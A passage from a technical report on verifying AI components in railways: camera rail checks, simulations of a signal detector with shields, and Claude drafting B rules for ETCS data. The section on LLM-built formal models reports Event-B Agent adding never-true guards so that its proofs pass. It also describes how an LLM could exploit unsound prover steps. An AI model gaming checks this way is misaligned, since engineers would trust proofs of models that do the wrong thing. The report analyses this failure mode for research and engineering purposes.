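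If a camera sees a point on a rail, nothing opaque is on the straight line between them. Suppose the camera is 2.5 m above the middle of a straight, level track. Seen from the front, its lines of sight to the rails form the two sloping sides of a triangle, with the camera at the top and a rail at each bottom corner. An obstacle hides part of a rail only if it crosses one of those sides. But a train is about 3 m wide and 4 m high, so it can also hit obstacles that are entirely inside or entirely outside the triangle and hide neither rail.

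Even an obstacle that does cross a side may hide the rail only further along. A line of sight that passes the obstacle at height a (in metres) continues beyond it before it reaches the track. If the obstacle is 50 m away, the hidden point is at a distance of

50 × 2.5 / (2.5 − a) metres

The table assumes that the controller measures perfectly and ends the free path where a rail first disappears:

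| Obstacle 50 m ahead | First hidden point on a rail | Reported free distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rock lying on one rail | 50 m | 50 m |
| Box midway between the rails, 1.2 m wide and 1 m high | 60 m | 60 m |
| Box midway between the rails, 0.5 m wide and 1 m high | None | No obstacle |
| Person standing 0.5 m outside one rail | None | No obstacle |
| Branch across the track, 2 m above the rails | 250 m | 250 m |
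| Branch across the track, 3 m above the rails | None | No obstacle |

The controller gets the distance right only for the rock. It detects the wide box but places the end of the free track 10 m behind it, and it does not detect the narrow box. The lower branch leaves 250 m of rail visible, although the train would hit the branch after 50 m. The code could be correct in all these cases. The controller would have verified that two rails are visible, which is a weaker property than the track being free.

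Other designs treat the two questions separately. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) explains that finding the rails with an on-board camera is a first step, which marks the region where a second step looks for obstacles. *RailSafeNet* (Valach and Gruber, 2025) follows this pattern for trams. One network finds the rails, another finds objects, and a set of rules estimates how far each object is from the track.

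A neighbouring track is a different problem, because it passes every geometric check and may be free when the train's own track is not. Henon says that multiple tracks need further details but does not give them. The controller could exclude a neighbouring track by requiring the path to begin directly under the train, but this would not exclude the wrong branch at a set of points, where two valid paths begin at the same place and separate further on. There, the controller would have to get the setting of the points from the signalling system or end the free distance at the points.

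Lines that are not rails can also look like rails in a single camera's image, because a small object nearby looks the same as a large one far away. Two lines half the normal gauge apart, 50 m away and 1.25 m below the camera, look exactly like rails at 100 m. They could be markings on the floor of a flat wagon. Jackson and colleagues set up a similar illusion for their model car by placing one lane line on the ground and the other on a raised platform. The pair looked correct in the camera image, but the monitor rejected it because lidar readings showed that one line was not on the ground.

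The second camera could help here if it is mounted some distance from the first. With the cameras 1 m apart, a point 100 m away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images and a point 50 m away by 20. The lines on the wagon would therefore not appear where rails at 100 m should be.

### Which problems are easier to check than to solve

Henon concludes that the method works best for problems that are easier to verify than to solve. Finding a track in an image is hard because the image may also contain things like shadows, roads and other tracks. Once the network has proposed a path, the controller only needs to examine the pixels along two lines and do some arithmetic to check it.

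This advantage depends on the answer coming with evidence that a short program can check. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the limit with graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Suppose a program has to decide whether two graphs have the same structure. If it answers yes, it can supply a list that pairs up their points, and a checker can go through the links one by one. If it answers no, there seems to be no such list, and a checker might have to try every possible pairing. (They add that checks with a random element can sometimes solve this problem.)

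"There is a track here" resembles the first answer, because the network can mark the rails in the image, while "There is nothing on the track" is more like the second. A network can draw a box around an obstacle as evidence that it exists, but no part of a camera image can be marked in the same way to show that an obstacle is absent. The German driverless-train project safe.trAIn (2025) assumes that obstacle detection currently requires machine learning, so the learned component would need some other evidence that the track is empty.

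Lidar can provide such evidence, as in the certificate for falling snow. If the two methods were combined, the verified rails would show where the train will travel, and a dense set of lidar points would show that the space above and beside the rails is empty. The controller would still have to stop for harmless objects because, as Jackson and colleagues concede, their lidar check cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

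CLEARSY has chosen another sensor for ECOTRAIN, a light rail shuttle unveiled at the end of 2025. CLEARSY (2026) describes a radar system that scans a section of track, compares the result with a reference image and signals to approaching trains whether the section is free or occupied. The system doesn't need a definition of what an obstacle looks like, because anything abnormal counts. However, scans of the empty track have to be nearly identical every time, or the system will report obstacles that are not there.

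## What happens when a real network drives a formal train model?

In a test on single images, a correct detection of a stop sign that the sign checker rejects counts as one lost detection. Whether the train then collides depends on what the steering software does next, whether a later image reveals the sign, and whether the train has a map of the signals. To study these factors together, the Düsseldorf group connected a real network and the real checker to its B model of the shunting yard and let them drive a simulated locomotive.

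### The yard in B

The model dates from 2023 and follows a case study supplied by Thales. A locomotive leaves track 347, passes a signal and a set of points, continues to a derailer (a device that deliberately throws a vehicle off the rails before it can enter a protected section) and stops at a wagon, close enough to couple. Gruteser, Geleßus and colleagues built the model from several parts:

| Part | Contents |
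|---|---|
| Environment | Track layout, true state of signals, points and derailers, positions of the train and of obstacles |
| Vision | What the perception system has reported |
| Control | How far the steering software lets the train go, given those reports |
| Train movement | At first any distance that is physically possible, then, in a refinement, only distances within the limit from Control |

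The events for signals work roughly like this (a simplified illustration, not the group's code):

```
detect_correct(s) =
  SELECT s ∈ visible THEN seen(s) := aspect(s) END ;
detect_wrong(s) =
  SELECT s ∈ visible THEN seen(s) :∈ ASPECT − {aspect(s)} END ;
move_forward(d) =
  SELECT d ∈ 1..allowed THEN position := position + d END
```

Here aspect(s) is what signal s actually shows, and seen(s) is the network's latest report of it. Another operation calculates `allowed` from these reports. If the network misses the signal, neither detection event occurs and seen(s) keeps its old value.

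Unlike an ordinary B model, this one can reach states that break its invariant, because a wrong value in `seen` can send the train past a stop signal. Gruteser, Geleßus and colleagues allowed this so they could study the consequences of the network's mistakes. They replayed 24 versions of the mission in ProB, one with every detection correct and 23 with objects missed or misread. When the network missed both the wagon and a person near it, the train hit both, and it still hit the wagon when the network recognised the person but not the wagon.

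### Model checking with perfect perception

The complete model was too large to check. From each position the train could move in up to 200 ways, because the distance was a parameter, and brake shoes (wedges that hold wagons in place) could lie anywhere on the track. The group therefore made reduced models without brake shoes or reversing, in which the train always moves the same distance and the positions of signals and points are known. They ran ProB on the university's computing cluster:

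| Errors the network can make, besides missing things | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 269,153 | 7 minutes |
| Misread signals | 480,409 | 12 minutes |
| Misread signals and points | 807,001 | 23 minutes |
| The same, and the steering software follows the misread points | over 16.8 million | stopped after almost 9 hours |

The last check ended when it exceeded 80 GB of memory, with many states still in the queue.

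For the three models that finished, ProB confirmed a property in temporal logic. Write M for "the train moves forwards", C for "the steering software has updated its decision, and the network has correctly detected all signals, points and obstacles and the course of the track", and D for a derailment, a collision or entry into a blocked section. The property is then

G (M ⇒ Y C) ⇒ G ¬D

G means "always" and Y means "in the previous state". In words, if every movement follows a completely correct detection, the train never gets into danger.

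The property guarantees nothing about a run in which the train moves even once after a mistake, because the assumption on the formula's left-hand side is then false and the whole formula is true whatever happens next. The models with misread signals contain many such runs, and ProB's result does not show that any of them is safe. Gruteser, Geleßus and colleagues call the assumption very strict and say that an AI system probably cannot meet it.

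### Error rates chosen by hand

To find out what happens when the assumption fails, the group gave each kind of detection a probability in SimB. These are the values for signals, with distances in the model's own units:

| Distance to the signal | Correct | Wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 21–30 | 64.9% | 3.51% | 31.59% |
| 41–50 | 39.9% | 6.01% | 54.09% |
| 91–100 | 4.9% | 9.51% | 85.59% |

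The numbers reflect the assumptions that detection improves as the train approaches and that the network is more likely to miss a signal than to misread it. The group called the values "artificial" and hoped to get real ones from its industrial partners.

The train had to be at least as safe as one with a human driver. The group had no figure for human drivers, so it provisionally required 99.9% of runs to be safe and 99.9% to complete the mission. SimB tested both claims at a significance level of 0.1% and accepted them.

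Acceptance means only that the runs did not provide strong enough evidence to reject the claim. If the true accident rate is one in 1,000, the chance of six or more accidents in 1,000 runs is about 0.06%, and the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. A test with 1,000 runs would therefore reject the claim after six accidents but accept it after five, which is five times the permitted rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without an accident.

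The result also depends heavily on the first row of the table, where the simulated network detects 99.9% of nearby signals. Each detection is a fresh random draw, so the network hardly ever misses the same signal twice in a row. The simulation therefore mainly shows that the steering software is safe enough if the network is already very good at close range.

### One step with a real network

In 2024 Gruteser and colleagues replaced the invented probabilities with a real network, a YOLOv8 model they had fine-tuned on railway signs. They used the same SimB interface that Vu and colleagues had used for the motorway agent. This version deals only with signals.

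The main difficulty is that the camera image has to match the state of the model. If the B model switches a signal to stop, the next image must show a stop signal. An ordinary video won't work, because its signals don't react to the model and its train doesn't brake. The group therefore took images from several videos of the yard and sorted them into collections by place and by what the signal showed.

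Suppose the train is 6 units from a signal that shows Sh0 (stop). A signal counts as visible from less than 10 units away, so one simulation step goes like this:

1. The program reads the train's position and the signal's state from the B model and picks a random image from the matching collection.
2. YOLOv8 analyses the image. If the checker is switched on, it accepts or rejects the detection.
3. The program compares the result with the true state in the model. A report of Sh0 triggers the event for a correct detection, and a report of Sh1 triggers the one for a wrong permission signal. There is also an event for a wrong stop signal. If no detection remains, no event occurs.
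4. After a detection, the steering software recalculates how far the train may go.
5. With a probability of 75% the train moves forwards. Otherwise something in the yard changes, such as a signal or a derailer.

The steps repeat until the train gets into danger, reaches the end of the route or has to stop at a signal.

The group also added a simple shield to the B model, based on a map of the signals. The shield ignores any detection where the map shows no signal. If the map shows a signal that the network has not reported, the shield blocks all movement, so the train stops in front of the signal.

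### Safe trains that do not move

Gruteser and colleagues simulated 500 runs for each combination of shield and checker. They also tried a version in which the checker examined only permission signals, so that it could never reject a stop signal. The intervals in this table are calculated from their results with the formula for SimB's estimates, or with the 3/n rule where no run was dangerous:

| Shield | Checker applies to | Safe runs | 95% interval | Average distance |
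|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | 100% | above 99.4% | 6.4 |
| No | All except stop signals | 100% | above 99.4% | 6.1 |
| No | All signals | 63.2% | 59.0–67.4% | 221.2 |
| Yes | Nothing | 82.8% | 79.5–86.1% | 247.8 |
| Yes | All except stop signals | 80.4% | 76.9–83.9% | 247.0 |
| Yes | All signals | 63.0% | 58.8–67.2% | 216.8 |

The first two rows look perfect because the train hardly moved. In each of those 1,000 runs, the network soon reported a stop signal that did not exist, and the train stopped for it. The train never got close enough to a real signal for the network to detect it correctly, so these runs don't show whether the train would have obeyed one.

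Dividing by distance makes the comparison fairer. With the shield alone, 86 of the 500 runs were dangerous and the train covered 123,900 units, or one dangerous situation per 1,440 units. With both shield and checker, the rate was one per 590 units. With neither, no run was dangerous, but the train covered only 3,200 units across all 500 runs. The 3/λ rule, applied to distance instead of time, then supports only the claim that the rate is below one per 1,070 units. The 100% record is therefore weaker evidence of safety per unit of distance than the shield's 82.8%.

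A single measure could count only the runs that are safe and also get through the yard. The published results seem to include such a measure as a second percentage, printed without a definition beside each distance. This percentage is 0% for the two settings in which the train hardly moved, 82.4% for the shield alone, and the same as the share of safe runs for the other three settings.

To compare two settings, one can calculate an interval for the difference between their proportions:

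(p̂₁ − p̂₂) ± 1.96 √(p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n)

Adding the full checker to the shield clearly made the train less safe. The difference from the shield alone is 19.8 percentage points, with an interval from 14.4 to 25.2. If the checker leaves stop signals alone, the difference is 2.4 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 7.2, so this version may be slightly worse than the shield alone, equally good or slightly better. Distinguishing a true difference of 2.4 points from zero would take about 2,000 runs per setting.

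### How a second safeguard made things worse

Gruteser and colleagues had not expected the checker to reduce safety. They replayed the dangerous runs in ProB and found that many followed a pattern like this:

| Step | Signal shows | Network reports | Checker | Latest accepted report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sh1 (free) | Sh1 | Accepts | Sh1 | Train moves |
| 2 | Sh1 | Sh1 | Accepts | Sh1 | Signal changes to Sh0 |
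| 3 | Sh0 (stop) | Sh0 | Rejects | Sh1 | Train moves |
| 4 | Sh0 | Sh0 | Rejects | Sh1 | Train passes the stop signal |

The network made no mistake here. The checker rejected two correct reports of the stop signal, and the steering software continued to rely on the old permission. The shield didn't intervene either, because it only requires that the network has reported a signal at the place shown on the map. This condition was met after step 1 and still held when the signal changed. Without the checker, the report in step 3 would have stopped the train.

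The number of detection events in all 500 runs shows how many reports the checker removed:

| With the shield, checker applies to | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| All except stop signals | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| All signals | 0 | 2,094 |

Exempting stop signals brings both columns back almost to where they were without a checker. So nearly all the reports that the full checker removed, false or correct, must have been reports of stop signals. In the test on generated images it was unclear how many of the wrongly rejected signs were stop signs, but in these images they were clearly the main problem. (The drop from 9,155 to 2,094 is not itself a rejection rate, since runs that end early contain fewer detections.)

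The checker also added little once the shield was in place. It is best at removing false detections, but the shield already ignores those at places without a signal. The remaining error is a report of Sh1 at a real signal that shows Sh0, which is the worst case in the yard. The version of the checker that examines only permission signals targets this error, but it produced no measurable improvement. This suggests that such misreadings caused few of the 86 dangerous runs with the shield alone, and that missed stop signals caused most of them.

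In the final report on the KI-LOK project, Leuschel and colleagues write that the shield helps reduce the effect of the checker's wrong rejections, since the train can stop at a known signal that it has not detected. The 2024 figures do not show this benefit, as 316 runs were safe with the checker alone and 315 with the shield added. The shield can help if the train has never detected the signal, but not if the train is still relying on an old permission.

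A better shield could let permissions expire. The train would have to stop unless the camera had confirmed the Sh1 within the last few images, so a rejected detection would cause a delay instead of a collision. The time limit would have to be short enough for the train to stop before the signal. A checker that rejects many correct reports of Sh1 would then stop the train often. Gruteser and colleagues plan to improve the shield's protection against missed signals but do not say how.

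### What the percentages depend on

A figure of 82.8% safe runs does not mean that a real locomotive would get into danger on one trip in six. In the simulation, something in the yard changes on average once for every three train movements, whereas real signallers do not normally put a signal back to stop in front of an approaching train, except in an emergency. If the simulated signals changed less often, old permissions would be wrong less often, and all the settings in which the train actually drives would probably look safer.

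A better network would also change the percentages, perhaps greatly. With the shield alone, more than two thirds of the network's detections were false. The group had not aimed for high accuracy, and YOLOv8 dates from 2023. The pattern in the four steps above could still occur with any network, because the network was right in those steps.

The intervals cover only the random choices within the simulation, because every run draws from the same collections of images. If one collection contains an unusually tilted stop sign that the checker always rejects, 50,000 runs would repeat this rejection many times and produce a very narrow interval without providing any evidence about stop signs in other yards.

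The program also simplifies distances. The network does not output a signal's distance, so the program places every detection at a fixed distance in front of the train. A real system would have to measure the distance, and a large error could make the shield ignore a real signal because the map shows none at the measured position.

No one has validated the whole simulation against real journeys. Gruteser and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator's validity is hard to verify and present their method as a way to find problems early. It did so here by revealing how the shield and the checker interact, which testing them separately would not have shown.

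### Replacing the network with a table

Running the network at every step is not the only way to bring its real error rates into a model. Gruteser and colleagues describe an alternative by Păsăreanu and colleagues, who replace the network with a random component whose probabilities come from a confusion matrix. This is a table that shows, for each true situation, how often the network gave each answer in a test. With invented numbers, it could look like this for signals:

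| Signal shows | Reported as stop | Reported as free | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Free | 2% | 88% | 10% |

A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, can then calculate the probability of an accident in the model rather than estimate it from random runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues also add guards that monitor the system while it runs.

A small calculation with these numbers shows why rejected stop signs matter so much. Suppose a signal changes to stop when the train already has permission and will receive three more images before it passes. Without a checker, each image fails to produce a stop report with a probability of 10%. If the images are independent, all three fail with a probability of

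0.1³ = 0.1%

Now add a checker that accepts only 80% of correct stop reports. The chance of an accepted stop report falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% per image, and the chance that all three fail rises to

0.28³ ≈ 2.2%

Rejecting one correct report in five has made this accident 22 times as likely.

The calculation is exact for the model, so it can handle events far too rare to appear in 500 runs. But the percentages in the matrix are estimates from a limited number of test images, and an exact calculation does not make them more accurate. A single matrix can also hide important differences, such as those between distant and nearby signals or between sun and fog. If the checker is included, the matrix needs the combined results of network and checker for each image, because a small or blurred sign can be difficult for both and two separate tables would not show this.

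Gruteser and colleagues say they could have extracted confusion matrices themselves, but they preferred to run the real network so that the simulation would reflect its actual behaviour. In their experiment, however, the two methods should give almost the same results. Each step draws a new image from a collection, independently of the previous one, so the answers for that collection come in fixed proportions and random order. A confusion matrix for each collection would describe them completely. Running the real network still lets engineers look at the image behind a dangerous run and recognise a stop sign that is difficult for the checker.

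Engineers would learn much more by running the real network on successive images from one journey, where errors tend to repeat, as in the taxiing example. If the checker's 20% of rejections all concerned the same signs, the probability of an accident in the calculation above would be at least 20% instead of 2.2%. Engineers cannot detect this difference with random images or a simple confusion matrix.

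Testing it requires a simulator that lets the B model control the signals and the train, and draws the matching camera view. Gruteser and colleagues had some success with a commercial train simulator, but it was not designed for a model that advances in discrete steps, and each run would have needed a new copy of the program. Car developers have an established open simulator, CARLA, while comparable railway tools were still under development in 2024.

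Later publications include further tests of the separate parts, such as Roßbach and Leuschel's 2025 test of the checker and Vu's new motorway shields. Jan Gruteser's page at Heinrich-Heine-Universität Düsseldorf also lists a 2025 overview article by the KI-LOK partners. For the combined simulation, Leuschel and colleagues suggest using images from a simulation environment built by Fraunhofer FOKUS, one of the partners. However, the tests of the sign checker suggested that error rates on computer-generated images can differ from those on real ones.

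## Can B rules and ProB catch a language model's mistakes?

A sign detector makes its mistakes while the train is moving, so any check on them has to work within a fraction of a second. Engineers also use language models to draft rules, programs and proofs. A draft stays the same once it is written, and people can spend weeks checking it before anything runs, with a computer doing part of the checking if the draft is in a formal language. Ter Beek and colleagues point out that a language model used this way stays outside the safety-critical system, so nobody has to certify the model itself.

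### From a clause in the standard to a verdict

CLEARSY is trying this on ETCS data, such as balise positions, gradients and speed limits, from a simulator it uses for training and tests. Lecomte and Germain describe the project, in which Claude, a language model from Anthropic, drafts the rules. Claude also wrote much of the software that reads the data. The CLEARSY Data Solver, the certified validation tool that contains ProB, evaluates the rules. Engineers review every draft before it enters the project.

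The rule about the distance between balises, shown earlier, goes through these steps:

1. The European specification for balises has a clause on the minimum distance within a group. CLEARSY's version of the clause requires 5 metres.
2. Claude drafts the rule in B's notation, along with short definitions that link names such as `group` to fields in the data.
3. An engineer who knows B compares the draft with the clause and sends it back if it is stricter or looser.
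4. A conversion program turns the simulator's database into a file for the solver. The solver multiplies distances by 100, so 5 metres becomes 500.
5. ProB searches for two balises that break the rule.
6. The solver reports a pass, a failure with the balises concerned, or that the data contain nothing to which the rule applies. An engineer examines each failure before anyone changes the data, because the mistake may be in the rule.

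The "nothing applies" verdict is useful because any statement about all the members of an empty set is true. For example, a rule about the maximum length of loop cables cannot fail on a line that has none, but reporting a pass would suggest that somebody had checked the loops.

### Seven failures and a refused file

Lecomte and Germain catalogued 147 rules from four ETCS specifications and sorted them by what it would take to check them:

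| Subject of the rule | Rules | Can the available data settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Track geometry | 43 | Yes |
| Content of balise messages | 45 | No, someone must decode the messages fully |
| Behaviour of the equipment on the train | 30 | No, this needs a simulation of that equipment |
| Operating procedures | 19 | No, the procedures are not in the track data |
| Encoding of messages | 10 | No, this needs checks on individual bits |

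Of the 43 rules that can be checked against the data, the project had written 22, or 15% of the whole catalogue. It had also written 60 rules based on engineering practice rather than a specific clause, for example that no balise may have a negative position. Claude also helped compile the catalogue. If it overlooked a clause and no reviewer noticed, that clause is missing from both the rules and the total of 147.

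The main test used a dataset in which the team had planted errors. Of 42 rules, 28 passed, 7 failed and 7 had no applicable data. Each failure matched a planted error, and the run took about five minutes. Lecomte and Germain do not give the number of planted errors, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate.

The 28 passes are weak evidence that those rules are right, since a rule that can never fail would also have passed. The balise-distance rule is not among the seven that failed, so this test does not show that it can detect balises that are too close together. CLEARSY's older practice of trying each rule on data containing the error it should detect would test this directly. Doing so for the full set of 82 rules would require inserting at least 82 errors.

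Apart from the tests with planted errors, the team had run only three rules on one of the simulator's ordinary scenarios, a single-track line with six balises, and all three passed.

The best-documented mistake is a scenario that Claude wrote for the simulator. The file was well formed and the project's parser read it correctly, but the simulator rejected it. Lecomte and Germain present this as proof that the checks work, since no invalid data entered the project. But the cause they give is that the file lacked a fingerprint, which consists of two codes that a separate program calculates. The simulator would have rejected even a perfect scenario without those codes, and this check would not have caught a wrong speed limit in a scenario that had them.

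### A rule that accepts bad data

ProB can show that data break a rule, but not that the rule means the same as the standard, because the standard is in ordinary language. For example, if two balises in a group are 3 metres apart, which is too close, the solver may miss them, depending on how Claude wrote the rule and where the balises are.

| Version of the rule | Both balises on one edge (no junction between them) | One balise on each side of a junction |
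|---|---|---|
| At least 500, for balises on the same edge | Reported | Not reported |
| At least 5, for balises on the same edge | Not reported | Not reported |
| At least 500, along any path | Reported | Reported |

The solver works in centimetres, so the version with 5 only flags balises less than 5 centimetres apart, even though it looks right next to a clause about 5 metres. The mistake is realistic, since Lecomte and Germain mention that early drafts of distance rules contained unscaled values.

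The version at the top of the table is the published one. It is correct for the pairs it compares, but it never compares balises on different edges. Distance checks across edges are listed among the 21 rules still to be written. Until those checks are added, data can pass this rule without satisfying the whole clause.

A B rule that is too strict gets noticed because it raises false alarms, but one that is too loose can miss mistakes without any warning. Bugs in ProB itself can go unnoticed in the same way.

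The overspeed incident at La Milesse shows how much can depend on having the right rule. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the train's ETCS display showed a limit of 170 km/h at points with a limit of 100 km/h, because of a data error that nobody had found during verification. One of the rules in CLEARSY's test requires every speed in the profile to be positive, and both 170 and 100 satisfy it. To find the error, someone has to write a rule that compares the speed profile with the limit for each set of points.

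Finding a loose or missing rule is therefore mostly up to the reviewers. Lecomte and Germain list eight kinds of material that people must review, from the match between clauses and rules to the solver's counterexamples. Reviewers and tools have caught several of Claude's mistakes, including distance rules that did not match their clause and confusion between positions along one edge and positions along the whole line. The article does not separate what the reviewers found from what the tools found, and it leaves the numbers of accepted, rejected and reworked drafts to a later publication. Even with those numbers, readers will not know how many wrong rules the reviewers accepted. To measure that, someone would have to slip known wrong rules in among the drafts.

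There are reasons to expect some mistakes to go uncaught. Ter Beek and colleagues cite research in which people accepted a language model's recommendations despite errors, and warn that wrong output can look convincing. In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025), Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues studied undergraduates who wrote B specifications with ChatGPT. They found that ChatGPT did not make the specifications more correct, and that students who trusted it less tended to do better.

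If two people write the same rule independently, ProB could make the reviewers' work easier by searching for data that one version accepts and the other rejects. For the versions with 500 and 5, it would quickly find two balises 3 metres apart, and an engineer could decide which verdict is right without reading any B. This would not help if both authors misread the clause in the same way, which is more likely if the same language model wrote both drafts.

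### Proved models that do the wrong thing

Language models can also write whole formal models with variables, events and invariants. *PAT-Agent* (2025) describes a system that writes formal models from ordinary language and corrects them with a model checker. The paper reports a 100% verification success rate on 40 tasks.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Event-B Agent*, adapted that system to Event-B and asked it to find the smallest value in a list. The resulting model started with 3 as its candidate and never changed it, so it could finish only if the smallest value was 3. Model checking found no error because the model was correct in that one case.

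Their own system, Event-B Agent, uses proofs as well as model checking. GPT-5 plans a series of refinements, writes a model for each, and changes the model or the proof when a proof obligation fails. They tested it on 27 systems, many of them textbook examples by Abrial. The final models had 182 proof obligations on average, and the tools proved 97.9% of them. Each system took about 74 minutes. By their count, Event-B Agent also met 94% of the written requirements, but the count relied on GPT-5 to label which part of the model represented which requirement.

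The same group then looked at behaviour. In *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches* (2026), Wang, Zuo and colleagues introduced a new system, ProGS, and compared it with the older ones on the same 27 systems, using a smaller language model for all of them. They ran correct reference models in ProB, recorded the sequences of events, and scored how well the generated models reproduced them:

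| System | Obligations proved | Match with correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent with model checking | 95.2% | 62.9% |
| PAT-Agent, adapted | 94.6% | 30.2% |
| Event-B Agent | 95.6% | 48.7% |
| ProGS | 96.7% | 69.7% |

All four systems proved nearly the same share of obligations, but their behaviour differed widely. Event-B Agent proved slightly more than the simple agent but behaved worse.

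The selection sort task shows how this can happen. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest value in the unsorted part of the list and swaps it to the front of that part. Event-B Agent could not prove that the swap kept the sorted part in order, so it added conditions to the event's guard that allowed the swap only if the smallest value was already at the front of the unsorted part. The proof then succeeded, but the model got stuck on lists that needed sorting.

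Strengthening an event's guard can only make it easier to prove that the event preserves the invariant, and an event that can never occur preserves every invariant. A language model tasked only with getting obligations proved can therefore succeed easily by writing guards that are never true.

ProGS reduces this risk by arranging the events as a tree of cases and checking that the cases at each branch cover every possibility. If a repair narrows one guard, the check shows which situations no longer have an event. ProB's deadlock search can also find mistakes like the one in the sorting model, if it tries an unsorted list. The score for correct behaviour is less useful in practice because it requires a correct reference model, which someone starting a new project does not have.

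### Proofs from an untrusted author

The danger is much smaller if the language model may write proofs but may not change the B model. A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The outcome does not depend on who wrote the proof or why, so even a language model's lucky guess is acceptable if every step is valid. The result is trustworthy only if the statement being proved is the right one, the permitted rules are valid, and the checker applies them correctly.

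Atelier B does not fully meet the last two conditions. Bergeron and Trélat (2026), in *BARReL*, give two examples in which its interactive prover accepts a contradiction. One starts from the claim that there is an integer that is not an integer. The user proposes the minimum of the empty set as an example, although the empty set has no minimum. The goal becomes

min(∅) ∈ ℤ ∧ min(∅) ∉ ℤ

and the prover accepts it. Atelier B's manual does warn that the command for proposing examples does not protect against undefined expressions. The other contradiction comes from an invalid rule in the database supplied with the tool.

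An engineer is unlikely to type min(∅) by accident, but a language model that tries thousands of commands until one closes the goal could well find such a shortcut. Replaying the finished proof would not expose it, because the same prover would accept the step again.

Bergeron and Trélat's tool, BARReL, allows independent checking by translating Atelier B's obligations into Lean, a widely used proof assistant in which a small central program checks every proof. Their translation requires users to prove that S has a smallest member before they can write min(S), so the contradiction above is impossible. Users still have to trust the translation, Lean's central program, and the part of Atelier B that generates the obligations.

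Two other projects take different routes:

- Dunne and Burel (2026), in *Verifying Atelier B's Predicate Prover*, deal with one of Atelier B's automatic provers, whose source code is not public. Their program rebuilds its proofs so that a separate proof assistant can check them. It covers 126 of the prover's 140 rules and has confirmed more than 100 proofs.
- Engels, Gruteser and Leuschel (2026), in *Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog*, added over 600 proof rules to ProB. Users can build a proof in ProB and send it to Rodin, the main tool for Event-B, for a second check. Rodin has no equivalent for some of the steps and accepts those without checking them.

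None of these checkers would reject the sorting model, because its proofs were valid. The mistake was in the model, so the statements to be proved were the wrong ones.

### What could become cheaper

Proof is one of the main sources of work in B. In the 2015 train protection project, people had to guide about 3,900 proofs. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, automatic provers left 120 obligations unproved across the models that ProGS wrote, and the language model's repairs reduced this to 38. At the same ratio, people in the 2015 project would have had about 1,200 proofs left to guide.

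That estimate is probably too optimistic. The 27 systems are small, and solutions to the textbook examples may have been in the language model's training data. ProGS also achieved its reduction by changing the events, and in a railway project a person would have to review every such change. If the language model only wrote proofs, there would be no such changes to review, but it would have fewer ways to deal with a failed obligation. Better automatic provers could reduce the same work without a language model, and CLEARSY (2025) is working on them with three research partners.

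For data validation, a language model would save time in drafting rules. An expert must still review each draft, but a rule derived from the ETCS specifications applies to every line that uses the system. A railway supplier can therefore justify a slow, careful review, since each rule needs to be reviewed only once.

Language models may save less work on confidential projects. CLEARSY gave Claude, which runs on Anthropic's servers, only public specifications and its own demonstration data. For customers' data, Lecomte and Germain expect to need a model that runs on private computers, and the available ones are weaker. The solver evaluates a rule the same way whichever model drafted it, but a weaker model would leave reviewers with more bad drafts to find. Lecomte and Germain have not yet measured how much work that would add.

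## What would it take to approve such a system?

Rail safety authorities approve a neural network or a certificate checker only as part of a larger system. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a position paper from the French rail safety authority, explains that an authorisation covers a complete vehicle or fixed installation. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the whole train is safe enough with the network on board.

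### What the standards ask for

Three European standards apply. EN 50126 sets out the process, in which engineers identify the hazards, assess the risks, decide how far to reduce each one, and choose a design. They also give each function a safety integrity level, which determines the level for its software. EN 50129 covers the safety case. EN 50716, which replaces EN 50128, covers the software. European countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw national standards that conflict with EN 50716.

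Under EU law, an applicant can show that a risk is tolerable by following established rules, comparing the system with a similar one that has a good record, or estimating the risk explicitly. EPSF expects the explicit estimate to matter most for new technology, which has no established rules or similar system to rely on. The usual design target is then 10⁻⁹ failures per hour if a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, and 10⁻⁷ if the accident would be less severe ("critical"). The applicant may use a weaker target if it can show that the target maintains the country's existing level of safety.

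The text of EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), rates development techniques for each level:

| Technique | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods, as a way of modelling | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof of software components | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof that data are correct | No recommendation | Highly recommended |
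| Running tests on software components | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Safety bag | Recommended | Recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | Not recommended | Not recommended |

A safety bag is a separate computer that monitors the main one and keeps it from doing anything unsafe, even if the bag cannot tell whether the main computer's actions are correct. Safety shields and certificate checkers work in a similar way.

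Under EN 50716, a company can write SIL 4 software without any formal method. Formal methods are one of ten highly recommended modelling techniques, along with flow diagrams and decision tables, and developers have to use only one of the ten. These ratings are weaker than Ter Beek and colleagues' description of EN 50128, which says formal methods are mandatory for the highest levels.

A proof does not replace testing either. At SIL 3 and 4, the approved ways to check a component combine tests, a measure of how much code the tests cover, and either a formal proof or static analysis, which examines code without running it. A company that wanted to omit unit tests, as on Line 14, could cite a note that lets developers reach the required coverage in later tests.

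According to the introduction to the CENELEC standard, no technique can yet prove that complex safety software is free of faults, especially faults in its specification and design.

### What "not recommended" means

Machine learning is rated as not recommended, but developers may still use it if they record their reasons in the quality assurance plan. They then have to persuade the assessor, who may accept the choice but doesn't have to. If developers use an approved combination of techniques instead, the assessor must accept the choice and checks only that they applied it correctly.

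CENELEC lists four problems with machine learning and is not confident that existing techniques, or those under development, can solve them:

- The training data may lack situations that will occur in service.
- Nobody can tell how much of a trained network the tests have covered, and static analysis cannot fill the gap.
- It is hard to check that the network has learned the right function, because its value lies in handling cases that nobody specified.
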